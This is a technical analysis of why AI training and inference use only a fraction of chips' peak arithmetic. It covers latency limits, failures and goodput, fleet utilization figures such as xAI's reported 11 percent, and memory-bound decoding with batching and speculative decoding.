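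Sequential operations also limit the size of a training run, however many chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this "latency wall" from the minimum time per training step. Each step passes forward and backward through every layer, with at least two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. Each multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small it is, because the kernel must start and signals must travel between chips. A model with 120 layers therefore needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, which allows about 1.8 billion steps in three months. If each step uses 4 million tokens and the model needs 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs to train.

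When bandwidth limits training, utilization might fall with the fourth root of the number of chips, so 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilization and train 8 times as fast. Once latency is the limit, adding chips doesn't speed up training at all.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, especially how fast the critical batch size grows. The baseline threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ assumes that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with roughly the fourth root, as under the rule from Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI puts the threshold at about 3 × 10³⁰, more than a hundred times higher. If it grows with the cube root, as DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024, the threshold rises to 3 × 10³³. More recent research on batch size supports growth with the number of tokens, which suggests that the baseline is somewhat pessimistic.

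Other assumptions are too favorable. The calculation ignores hardware failures and assumes that experts receive equal numbers of tokens. It also assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but Beam used 48, or about 1,000 per active parameter. Training a smaller model on more tokens requires more sequential steps and leaves less work in each step to divide among chips.

Faster links would help, but only up to a point. If NVLink could join any number of H100s, the threshold for dense models would rise to 4 × 10²⁹. Cutting all latencies to a tenth would raise it to only 1 × 10²⁹, but both changes together would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. The GB300's racks of 72 GPUs are a step toward larger NVLink groups, but bandwidth between servers has only doubled since the H100, from 50 to 100 GB/s per GPU, while 16-bit peak throughput has grown 2.5-fold.

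### How much better scheduling can recover

Current clusters are far below these thresholds, so most communication losses in today's runs are not inevitable. Ding and colleagues found that, at small scale, one training program could take up to three times as long as another on identical hardware, even with the best settings for each.

Well-tuned software has much less left to gain. In Nvidia's DeepSeek-V4-Pro test on 256 GPUs, waiting for weights and gradients took 13 percent of each step. Eliminating that wait would make training at most 1.15 times as fast, raising throughput from 944 to about 1,085 TFLOP/s per GPU, or from 19 to 22 percent of the FP8 peak. Exchanging tokens between experts may add some waiting. But most of the unused peak throughput in that test was lost while the GPUs were computing, because of slow or memory-bound kernels and reduced clock speeds.

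In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) reached a similar conclusion at a much smaller scale. They trained Llama 3 8B with full sharding on one server of eight AMD GPUs. Reduced clock speed accounted for more of the gap to theoretical performance than imperfect overlap or kernel launches. Training on a single server doesn't use the slow network between machines, so this result alone is weak evidence about large clusters.

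Overlapping more data transfer with arithmetic doesn't always speed up training. When Ding and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on A100s, steps with more overlap could take longer, because the settings that increased overlap also increased the amount of data to move. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that overlap can also slow kernels down, because transfers and arithmetic use the same parts of the chip. DeepSeek's engineers reached the power limit because their combined kernel keeps the arithmetic units, memory and network busy at once. Subtracting all the hidden transfer time from the step time will therefore overestimate the gain.

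Some waiting comes from differences between GPUs. In Nvidia's earlier fully sharded software, exposed waiting for weights in the backward pass rose from 0.34 seconds per step on 256 GPUs to 1.26 seconds on 1,024. On 512 GPUs it varied widely from step to step, almost entirely because of waiting for the last GPU in a group to start its transfer. Go and colleagues found that GPUs in hotter positions lowered their clocks more, which delays every GPU that needs their results. The new scheduling absorbs small delays by requesting data earlier, but software can't make up for a GPU that is consistently slow.

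Scheduling can remove most pipeline idle time and hide any transfer that takes less time than the independent arithmetic available to cover it. If the transfer takes longer than that arithmetic, no order of operations can hide all of it. The delay can then be reduced only by giving each GPU more tokens, sending fewer bytes or buying faster links. More tokens per GPU require more memory, and eventually a larger batch or fewer GPUs. Latency is the hardest limit to change, and Epoch AI notes that it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of the hardware. For now it slows large runs very little, because a typical matrix multiplication in training takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the delay in starting it.

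## How much chip time is lost outside the training step?

A run's MFU usually covers only the hours when it is taking training steps. But a company also pays for its chips while a failed job restarts, while a cluster waits for its next job, and while researchers study the results of the last one. Utilization averaged over all of the company's chips and all hours can be less than half that of its best run.

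### How the losses multiply

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes how Google measures these losses on its TPUs by multiplying three fractions. Scheduling goodput is the share of all chip time in which a job has every chip it needs. A job that needs 1,000 chips can't start with 999, so those 999 count as idle until the last one is available. Runtime goodput is the share of the time with all chips available that the job spends on progress it later saves. This excludes start-up, waiting for data and work lost in a crash. Program goodput is the time the model's arithmetic would take at peak speed divided by the time it actually takes, which is similar to MFU.

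Splitting runtime goodput into its two parts, time spent running and work kept, gives four factors:

fleet utilization = share of chips assigned × share of assigned time running × share of running time not repeated × MFU within the step

A company's training software might reach an MFU of 40 percent. If jobs hold 70 percent of the company's chips on average, run for 75 percent of the time they hold them, and keep 92 percent of the work they do, its average MFU across the fleet is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.92 × 0.40, or 19 percent.

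A fleet's average utilization can be just as low with few idle chips, because most jobs are less well tuned than the largest one. Suppose jobs hold 95 percent of the chips. Half of those chips train the main model at 40 percent MFU and spend 77 percent of their time on work that isn't later lost, for an effective 31 percent. The other half run experiments that average 10 percent. Counting the idle chips, the fleet average is again 19 percent.

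The factors also affect one another. If a chip often waits for the CPU that feeds it, speeding up the program only makes the chip wait longer. Program goodput rises, runtime goodput falls, and the product stays the same.

### Failures and restarts

In a large training run, every GPU needs results from others at every step, so one failure stops them all. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time training. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. GPU failures accounted for 30.1 percent and GPU memory faults for 17.2 percent. Overall, there was about one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

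To recover from a failure, the software first has to detect it, which is hard because a GPU waiting for a failed GPU looks the same as one waiting for a slow GPU. Nvidia's communication library waits ten minutes by default before it times out, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery. The job then needs a replacement machine, and all the GPUs have to set up their connections again, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. Finally, the GPUs load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, and repeat every step since then.

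Engineers have to choose how often to save. If a save pauses the run for C minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average, then saving costs a fraction C/T of the time. Repeated work costs about T/(2M), because the average failure comes halfway between two checkpoints. With R minutes per restart, the total loss is roughly

C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

and it is smallest when T = √(2CM). With a half-minute pause and a failure every 280 minutes, the best interval is 17 minutes. Saving and repeated work then cost 3 percent each, and ten-minute restarts cost another 3.6 percent.

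Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s and had to recover from failures 103 times in about 20 days, or about once every 280 minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines goodput as the share of a run's time spent on steps that are part of the final model. It gives 77.0 percent for the main training phase, so 23 percent of the time was lost. Goodput was 73.2 percent until Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps, and 92.3 percent after that. The relaunch included better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and stricter hardware checks, among other fixes. The increase in goodput sped up training as much as making every step 1.26 times as fast would have.

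| Run | GPUs | Period | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 54 days | over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model, 2025 | 9,600 | 3 months | 97% |
| Beam, main phase, 2026 | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 77.0% |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 6,144 | 3.4 days | 92.3% |

Operators don't all count lost time the same way. Reflection includes repeated steps. *MoFa* (2025), a performance model for training runs, subtracts time spent on start-up, recovery and checkpoint saving. The ByteDance figure, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, is productive training time divided by elapsed time. A difference of a few percentage points between companies may therefore mean little, but the gap between 77 and 97 percent is too large for definitions alone to explain.

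Goodput also doesn't account for slow steps after a restart. Beam's GPUs took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete their first step after a restart, and another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their normal MFU. In 19 cases the job crashed again before returning to full speed. The slow steps lowered average MFU from 21 to 18 percent.

Beam's utilization over the whole period was lower still, at about 13 percent. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 21.9 days at peak speed. The figure is lower partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days.

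Some interruptions had causes other than broken chips. Power problems shut down Reflection's entire fleet several times. Login credentials expired mid-run and crashed the job. A bug in Nvidia's communication library made the job hang instead of stopping with an error when a network card failed. New software also causes failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) traces several crashes to the first use of code for training on long texts.

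Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without any error message. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to such silent corruption, and Google estimated that one event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). These faults can waste more chip time than a crash if they are found late, because the developer may have to discard every training step since the corruption.

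### Slow chips and late data

A chip can slow a run without failing. Each step ends only when the slowest GPU finishes, so one GPU that runs 10 percent slow can delay thousands of others by nearly as much. Brief pauses also cause delays, and if each of 6,144 processes pauses in one step out of a thousand, almost every step contains a pause. Most training software is written in Python, and Python programs stop now and then to clear unused memory. Reflection turned off these automatic pauses and had all the processes clear their memory together every 50 steps.

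A few machines often cause most of the trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes the training of the language model Solar Open on 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. Over 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a job. Reflection graded its servers and used the best 16 of the 18 in each rack. The other two ran low-priority jobs and stood by as replacements. This shortens recovery but keeps 11 percent of the GPUs out of the main run.

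GPUs also sit idle when training data arrives late. Text takes little bandwidth. At Beam's steady speed, its 6,144 GPUs used about 21 million tokens per second, or about 80 megabytes per second at four bytes per token. A program that reads ahead can easily supply that much unless the storage system stalls, as Reflection's did several times. On the Solar Open cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared only at around 60 servers, and tests with two to four servers did not reveal it. Wongpanich and colleagues note that data loading can be a more regular bottleneck for models that take in large amounts of data.

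### Gaps between jobs

The technology news outlet The Information describes training as "bursty" because chip use jumps during an experiment, then drops while researchers analyze the results and decide what to try next. Delays between large training projects are also normal, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-center research organization, because a job that will take weeks or months depends on so many preparations.

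A company with many teams can run one team's jobs on chips that another team leaves idle. Google's scheduling goodput was above 95 percent for jobs of every size. To free up chips, the scheduler tends to interrupt medium-sized jobs, because interrupting a very large job would waste a long start-up, and very small jobs usually finish before anything interrupts them.

A smaller laboratory pays for high occupancy with longer waits. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random and a cluster runs them one at a time. If the cluster is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average job waits

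u ÷ (1 − u)

job lengths before it starts. That is 4 job lengths when the cluster is busy 80 percent of the time and 19 when it is busy 95 percent of the time. Large shared fleets do much better than this model, but in any fleet some idle capacity lets researchers start experiments promptly.

### Waiting for generated text

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, causes a different kind of waiting. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model grades them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. In the simplest setup, the trainer waits for the whole batch to finish. If most answers take one minute and the longest takes ten, most of the chips are mostly idle for nine minutes. Answers that involve running code or searching the web can take longer still.

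Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting. One group of GPUs generates answers continuously while another trains on the finished ones. The drawback is that the answers come from slightly outdated weights. Reflection trained Beam this way for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s. It used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating GPUs for every training GPU, so 16 to 20 percent of the GPUs were training at any time.

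This ratio implies very low utilization, because generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If the trainer uses each generated token once, each generating GPU has between a sixteenth and a twelfth of a training GPU's utilization. If the trainer's MFU was 14 percent, as in Beam's earlier phase with 32,000-token texts, the generating GPUs ran at about 1 percent and the whole system at 3 to 4 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out prompts, tool output and any answers the trainer discarded. Even so, faster generation would help far more than a faster trainer.

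Failures do less damage in this arrangement because the trainer and the other servers can keep running when one generating server fails. Automatic systems resolved 89 of the 99 failures that Reflection recorded. One large fault took down several racks and caused the loss of about 7 percent of the answer groups in a batch.

### Measurements of whole fleets

Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia report that training MFU in the company's own clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 percent they consider healthy. The average covers only the roughly one-fifth of workloads with MFU data, so MFU in the rest may have been higher or lower. It also excludes idle chips, so an average over all chips would presumably have been lower.

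The 608 H100 jobs that the team compared with its hardware counters averaged 25 percent MFU. The average was 35 percent for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 13.6 percent for jobs on 5,888 GPUs. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the average for all jobs to about 23 percent.

NVIDIA's December 2026 article on TFU, the estimate based on those counters, covers far more chip time. According to the machine-written summary at the top of the article, the measurements span 54.8 million GPU-hours, or about 6,300 GPUs running for a year. General language-model training averaged 17.2 percent TFU, while the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40 percent. TFU includes repeated work, so the average MFU was probably lower than 17 percent.

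Some of the gap between average and best comes from simple mistakes. Removing a debugging option made one robotics job about 2.5 times as fast. The option was in the team's shared code, where it could have slowed later jobs too.

### xAI's 11 percent

The lowest MFU reported for a major laboratory is xAI's. In spring 2026, The Information reported that it had been about 11 percent in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent.

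Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes the memo in which xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* reports a target of 50 percent, with no stated date.

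Mujtaba is almost certainly wrong to interpret the 11 percent as the share of GPUs in use (about 60,000 out of 550,000), because MFU doesn't measure how many chips are in use. Mujtaba's reasoning would imply that Meta used only about 6,600 of its 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3. Mujtaba also compares xAI's figure with utilization rates of 43 percent at Meta and 46 percent at Google. Those match the best MFU in the Llama 3 run and PaLM's MFU, so they are probably results from single runs, not fleet averages.

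The 11 percent could still be either the MFU of xAI's training runs or an average that includes idle time, but most of the evidence favors training runs. Nicolls's complaint was about training performance. gentic.news, relaying a post by SemiAnalysis, reports that xAI's training software, built on Google's JAX, reached less than 10 percent MFU. SpaceX was writing a replacement by May, and Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports Musk's claim that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on very large runs. Ten times 11 percent would exceed the chips' peak, so the claim is possible on the same chips only if JAX ran far below 11 percent on the largest jobs or if the new software uses a narrower number format.

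Weaker evidence points to a fleet average. The Information mentions bursty research as a cause of low utilization, and pauses between experiments would lower a fleet average but not the MFU of a run in progress. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a brief summary of The Information's reporting, adds that some teams reran finished tests to appear busier. They would have had little reason to do so unless someone was tracking how much of the time their chips were in use.

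If xAI's 11 percent is an average over all chips and hours, it is close to the 13 percent that Reflection got from Beam's GPUs over 21.9 days. If it is the MFU of running jobs, it is little more than a quarter of what Meta achieved on H100s, which make up part of xAI's fleet. In that case, better software could make xAI's training several times as fast. The 50 percent target seems realistic only for individual runs, and even there it would exceed the 43 percent that Meta reached with its best configuration.

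### How much software can recover

Better software and operations can recover most of the time lost to failures. If Beam had kept its steady MFU of 21 percent throughout and matched ByteDance's 97 percent effective time, the run would have gone about 1.5 times as fast. At 97 percent, perfect reliability would add only 3 percent. Larger clusters will need faster recovery just to keep the same share of effective time. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that took ten minutes to restart would spend a quarter of its time restarting.

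A company like Google has less to gain from better scheduling. It already assigns more than 95 percent of its chip time, so perfect scheduling could raise output by at most 5 percent, and it has already used AI to find a better scheduling rule. A laboratory with long gaps between experiments can gain more, provided it has useful low-priority work to fill them.

The low MFU of small experiments is harder to judge. In Nvidia's fleet, the best-tuned runs had 1.7 to 2.3 times the average utilization, but tuning every job to that level would not have been worthwhile. If tuning takes a week and doubles the speed, a run that would have taken less than two weeks finishes sooner without it. Many experiments last only hours or days, and researchers may change the model before the next one. Much of this loss is therefore reasonable when researchers are trying many ideas quickly, at least while tuning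 takes them days. If an automated system could do the same tuning in an hour, any run longer than two hours would finish sooner with it.

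## Why does text generation use so little of a chip's arithmetic?

Generating text often uses less than 10 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic, much less than training does, mainly because memory bandwidth is limited. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight it reads. The waste is expensive, since the total cost of running language models now rivals or exceeds the cost of training them in some cases (Erdil, *Inference economics of language models*, Epoch AI, 2025).

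### One weight, one token

During prefill with a 2,000-token prompt, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 2,000 times, which is enough to make the multiplication compute-bound.

During decode, the chip has to finish a complete pass through the model before it can start on the next token, because each new token depends on the one before it. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, far too little to hold a large model between passes, so the chip reads every active weight from main memory again for each token.

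A B300 has a memory bandwidth of roughly 8 terabytes per second and an FP8 peak of roughly 4.5 PFLOP/s. If it runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 for a single user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token. That takes at least 8.75 milliseconds, so the user can receive at most 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion FLOPs, which takes 0.031 milliseconds at peak speed, so even a perfect program would use only about 0.4 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

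The obvious remedy is to serve many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Erdil applies the roofline formula to b users of a model with N parameters of p bytes each, which gives a shortest time per step of

max(pN ÷ W, 2Nb ÷ P)

where W is the memory bandwidth and P the peak throughput. The two terms are equal when b is pP ÷ 2W, or about 280 users in this example. The number of parameters cancels out, so the answer is the same for a dense model of any size. Up to that point extra users cost nothing. Each one still gets 114 tokens per second, while the chip's total output rises from 114 to about 32,000.

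Mixture-of-experts models need many more users. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so different users need different weights. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, calculate that if tokens choose experts at random, a batch of b tokens uses an average of

256 × (1 − (31/32)ᵇ)

experts per layer. One token uses 8 experts, 32 tokens use 163, and 128 tokens use 252. With 128 users the system therefore reads almost the entire model at every step, yet the average expert processes only four tokens. Giving each expert 280 tokens would take about 9,000 users.

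### The cache that every user adds

These calculations leave out attention. To look up information from earlier tokens, each layer needs two lists of numbers for every one of them, called a key and a value. Recomputing these for each new token would mean repeating the prefill every time, so the software stores them in memory as the KV cache. Its size per token of context is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

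where the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each. In a 16-bit format, its cache takes 516 kilobytes per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, list the same figure, along with 328 kilobytes for Qwen-2.5 72B and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form.

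The cache becomes very large in long conversations. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a new coding-agent test with a median input of 140,000 tokens. At that length, a single user's cache would take 72 gigabytes with Llama 3.1 405B and 9.8 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3.

Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token, because users share the weights but not their caches. Erdil considers Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they generate. The weights are 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven users, the chips read more cache than weights. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens at any batch size.

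The arithmetic intensity of attention during decode also doesn't depend on batch size. Erdil puts it at 2g ÷ p FLOPs per byte, where g is the number of attention heads that share one KV head and p is the number of bytes per stored number. If g is 8 and the numbers are 16-bit, the intensity is 8 FLOPs per byte, compared with a ridge point of about 280 on Nvidia's recent chips. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception because its KV cache compression reduces memory reads but adds a lot of arithmetic.

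Caches also take up memory, which limits the number of users. Suppose the example chip has 288 gigabytes, as a GB300 does, and the 70-billion-parameter model has the same cache size as Qwen-2.5 72B. The weights leave 218 gigabytes for caches. The table shows what a perfect program could achieve if it read the weights and caches at full bandwidth.

| Context (tokens) | Users | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per chip | Share of peak arithmetic |
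|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 112 | 112 | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 50 | 58 | 2,920 | 10% |
| 4,096 | 162 (memory full) | 28 | 4,510 | 15% |
| 32,768 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.5% |
| 32,768 | 10 | 45 | 450 | 2.3% |
| 32,768 | 20 (memory full) | 28 | 560 | 2.8% |

With 32,768 tokens of context, 20 users fill the memory, far short of 280. More memory would hardly help, because reading a user's cache takes 27 times as long as doing that user's share of the arithmetic. Even with unlimited users, the chip would use only 3.7 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

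Larger systems have the same problem. Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that 32 H100s running DeepSeek-V3 each have about 20 gigabytes left for caches, enough in total for at most 279 users at a context of 32,768 tokens. That is fewer than nine users per GPU, and the average expert gets about nine tokens per step.

### Bandwidth utilization

Every row of the table describes a program with no headroom on that chip, yet FLOP utilization ranges from 0.4 to 15 percent. For decode, the counterpart of a single kernel's memory usage efficiency is bandwidth utilization:

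bytes that a step must read ÷ (step time × peak memory bandwidth)

The bytes are the active weights and the users' caches, each counted once. All six rows score 100 percent.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a speech model with about 8 billion parameters on one H100. Handling one request at a time, the model generated 52.7 tokens per second at an MFU of 0.1 percent. The chip had to read about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which took up roughly a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Better software could therefore make generation for a single user at most four times as fast, even though the MFU seems to leave room for a thousandfold speedup.

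A score of 100 percent is not achievable in practice. The best streaming kernel on an H100 reached 92 percent of the specified bandwidth, and Erdil assumes that real systems sustain 75 percent. Mazurek and Schreiber assume only 50 percent, though they describe their efficiency factors as arbitrary and tuned them to match measured speeds.

### Speed for each user or output for all

The table also shows that every provider has to choose between a chip's total output and the speed each user gets. With 4,096 tokens of context, going from 1 user to 162 multiplies the chip's output by 40 but cuts each user's speed to a quarter.

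Real systems show a steeper trade-off. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark, formerly called InferenceMAX, that continuously tests serving software on many kinds of chips. In one configuration SemiAnalysis reports, raising speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second lowered output per GPU from about 5,900 to 200. Some customers pay extra for fast responses, so low output per chip can be a deliberate choice rather than a sign of poor software.

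More memory capacity helps mainly when each user receives tokens slowly. Reading all 288 gigabytes of the example chip's memory takes 36 milliseconds, so a chip that reads all of it at each step can give each user at most 28 tokens per second. To offer higher speeds, a provider has to read only part of the memory at each step, so more capacity wouldn't help.

To give one user more than 114 tokens per second, the provider has to split the weights over several chips so that each reads only part of them. If data moved between chips without delay, Erdil explains, eight times as many chips could generate tokens four times as fast at half the utilization, and the provider could repeat this indefinitely. But the chips have to combine partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes time however little data it carries. Erdil's basic model is

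time per token = layers × 4 × delay per exchange + max(read time, arithmetic time) ÷ chips

where the read and arithmetic times are those of a single chip. The delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond a certain number, adding chips makes generation slower. For Llama 3 70B in 16 bits on H100s, the model gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second, on 26 GPUs.

Near that maximum, the time per token depends on the cube root of the time needed to read the weights, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens it by only about 20 percent. Erdil concludes that delays between chips limit the fastest generation of short texts more than memory bandwidth does. Long contexts are different, because reading the caches takes so much of the time.

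A more detailed version of the model adds about 4 microseconds to launch each kernel and 6.8 to start each exchange. With four of each per layer, these delays total 3.5 milliseconds per token in a language model with 80 layers, which would limit it to 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. For DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits on H100s, the detailed model gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second.

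The basic model fits the available data fairly well. It predicts that time per token grows with the square root of a dense model's size, which almost exactly matches Google's best results for three PaLM models. In 2024, the fastest providers on Nvidia chips appeared to be within a factor of about two of the model's predicted speed limits for two Llama models. But launch and exchange delays come largely from software, so better software can raise these limits.

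### Filling the batch

Serving software uses several methods to bring a chip closer to its bandwidth limit. The most basic is continuous batching, in which the scheduler removes finished requests and adds new ones after every step. Answers vary in length, so if a batch had to finish before the next could start, short answers would leave empty places in the batch while the chip still read all the weights at each step.

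Programs such as vLLM, a widely used open-source server, also store the cache in small blocks that can go anywhere in memory, which wastes less space and leaves room for more users. Wang and colleagues used vLLM to serve up to 512 requests at once with their speech model. Output rose from 52.7 to 5,694 tokens per second, and MFU rose from 0.1 to 10 percent. The baseline used no batching, so these gains don't measure the advantage of continuous batching over fixed batches.

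Another method is to run prefill and decode on separate chips. When they share a chip, each new prompt interrupts users already receiving answers. Prefill also needs fewer GPUs because it uses them better, while decode benefits from a large group. Separation removes the interruptions and lets engineers tune each phase separately, but it doesn't reduce the number of bytes decode has to read.

The drawback is that the cache has to move from one group of chips to the other. For a 5,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3, the cache is about 350 megabytes, which takes 7 milliseconds to send over a link of 50 gigabytes per second.

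DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes in FP8, more than eight H100s can hold. Spreading a model's experts over more GPUs means each GPU stores and reads fewer of them and has more memory left for caches. Each expert also receives tokens from the users of every GPU in the group, so each read of its weights is used for more tokens. Across 72 GPUs, the 9,000 users needed to keep DeepSeek-V3's experts compute-bound amount to 125 per GPU.

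The gain shrinks in very large groups of GPUs because each GPU keeps its own copy of the attention weights, about 11 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3. Beyond 64 GPUs, that copy can take up more memory than the GPU's share of the experts.

Spreading experts across GPUs also makes the network a limit on speed. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending each token to nine experts and returning the results takes 121 microseconds per layer. The system alternates between two batches, computing one while it transfers the other, so each of the model's 61 layers takes at least 242 microseconds. That adds up to 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. At the 900 gigabytes per second they give for links within a GB200 rack, the same calculation allows about 1,200 tokens per second.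 They stress that nobody has tested this figure, and it ignores the fixed delays that dominate in Erdil's model.

Uneven use of the experts slows inference, as it does training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that SGLang, another open-source serving program, ran prefill on H100s 15 percent slower in its default setup than in an ideal case where every expert received equal work.

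### More tokens from each pass

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token using a corrected set of probabilities. This correction keeps the output's probabilities exactly the same as if the large model had written every token itself.

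If the software accepts each token with probability a, a draft of k tokens produces an average of

(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens per pass. With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, that is about three. The extra arithmetic is almost free while the chip is waiting for memory, and one reading of a user's cache serves the whole draft. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second while raising the cost per token by only 12 percent.

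DeepSeek-V3 can use multi-token prediction to draft one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80 to 90 percent of these drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast for each user. But total throughput falls slightly, and the method helps less when the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Merging a whole model pass into one kernel is the most extreme form of operator fusion and is meant to reduce the launch delays. Serving software normally runs thousands of separate kernels. Recording and replaying them speeds up the launches, but on-chip data is still lost between kernels.

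TileRT, which SemiAnalysis tested in August 2026, compiles the entire decode pass in advance into one kernel that keeps running on the GPU. Some of the kernel's thread groups fetch data while others do multiplications or exchange results with other GPUs. Intermediate results can stay on the chip.

SemiAnalysis ran TileRT on eight B200s with GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The eight chips can read 64 terabytes per second from memory, and generating each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of FP8 weights, so memory bandwidth would allow about 1,520 tokens per second. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, TileRT generated 494 tokens per second for one user, or 32 percent of that limit. The best conventional program reached 136 tokens per second in FP8, which would be 9 percent.

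The remaining gap to the bound is a factor of 3.1. If the run used speculative decoding, the gap would be larger because each pass would produce more than one token. At 1.8 tokens per pass, bandwidth utilization would be 18 percent. Software may not be able to close the whole gap, since the delay before data arrives from memory has not improved between chip generations even as bandwidth has doubled or tripled.

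TileRT trades throughput per GPU for speed per user. The version SemiAnalysis tested serves one request at a time on all eight GPUs, and it used about 0.1 percent of their peak arithmetic. With 8,000-token prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output, and gave its one user 340 tokens per second. A conventional system on GB300s processed 240 tokens per second per GPU and gave each of its 12 users 154. TileRT also supports few model designs because it has to be rebuilt for each one.

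### Measured throughput

In early 2025, DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for its own service. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each server of eight H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links between chips) processed an average of 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. DeepSeek had cached about 56 percent of the input tokens from earlier requests, so each GPU computed about 4,000 input tokens per second.

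The table compares these figures with later results for the same model design. Utilization counts 2 FLOPs for each of 37 billion active parameters and leaves out attention, so the percentages understate how much arithmetic the chips did.

| System | Chip | Input tokens/s per chip | Share of FP8 peak | Output tokens/s per chip | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, early 2025 | H800 | 4,000 | 15% | 1,850 | 7% |
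| SGLang, May 2025 | H100 | 6,540 | 24% | 2,790 | 10% |
| SGLang, September 2025 | H20 | 2,060 | 52% | 710 | 18% |
| SGLang, September 2025 | GB200 | 18,470 | 27% | 9,090 | 13% |
| vLLM | H200 | – | – | 2,200 | 8% |
| MLPerf, 2026 | GB300 | – | – | 9,390 | 14% |

The SGLang results come from the project's own tests. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers the H100, its *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers the H20, and its *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) covers the GB200. vLLM reported the H200 figure from multi-server tests. Prompt lengths and per-user speeds differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little.

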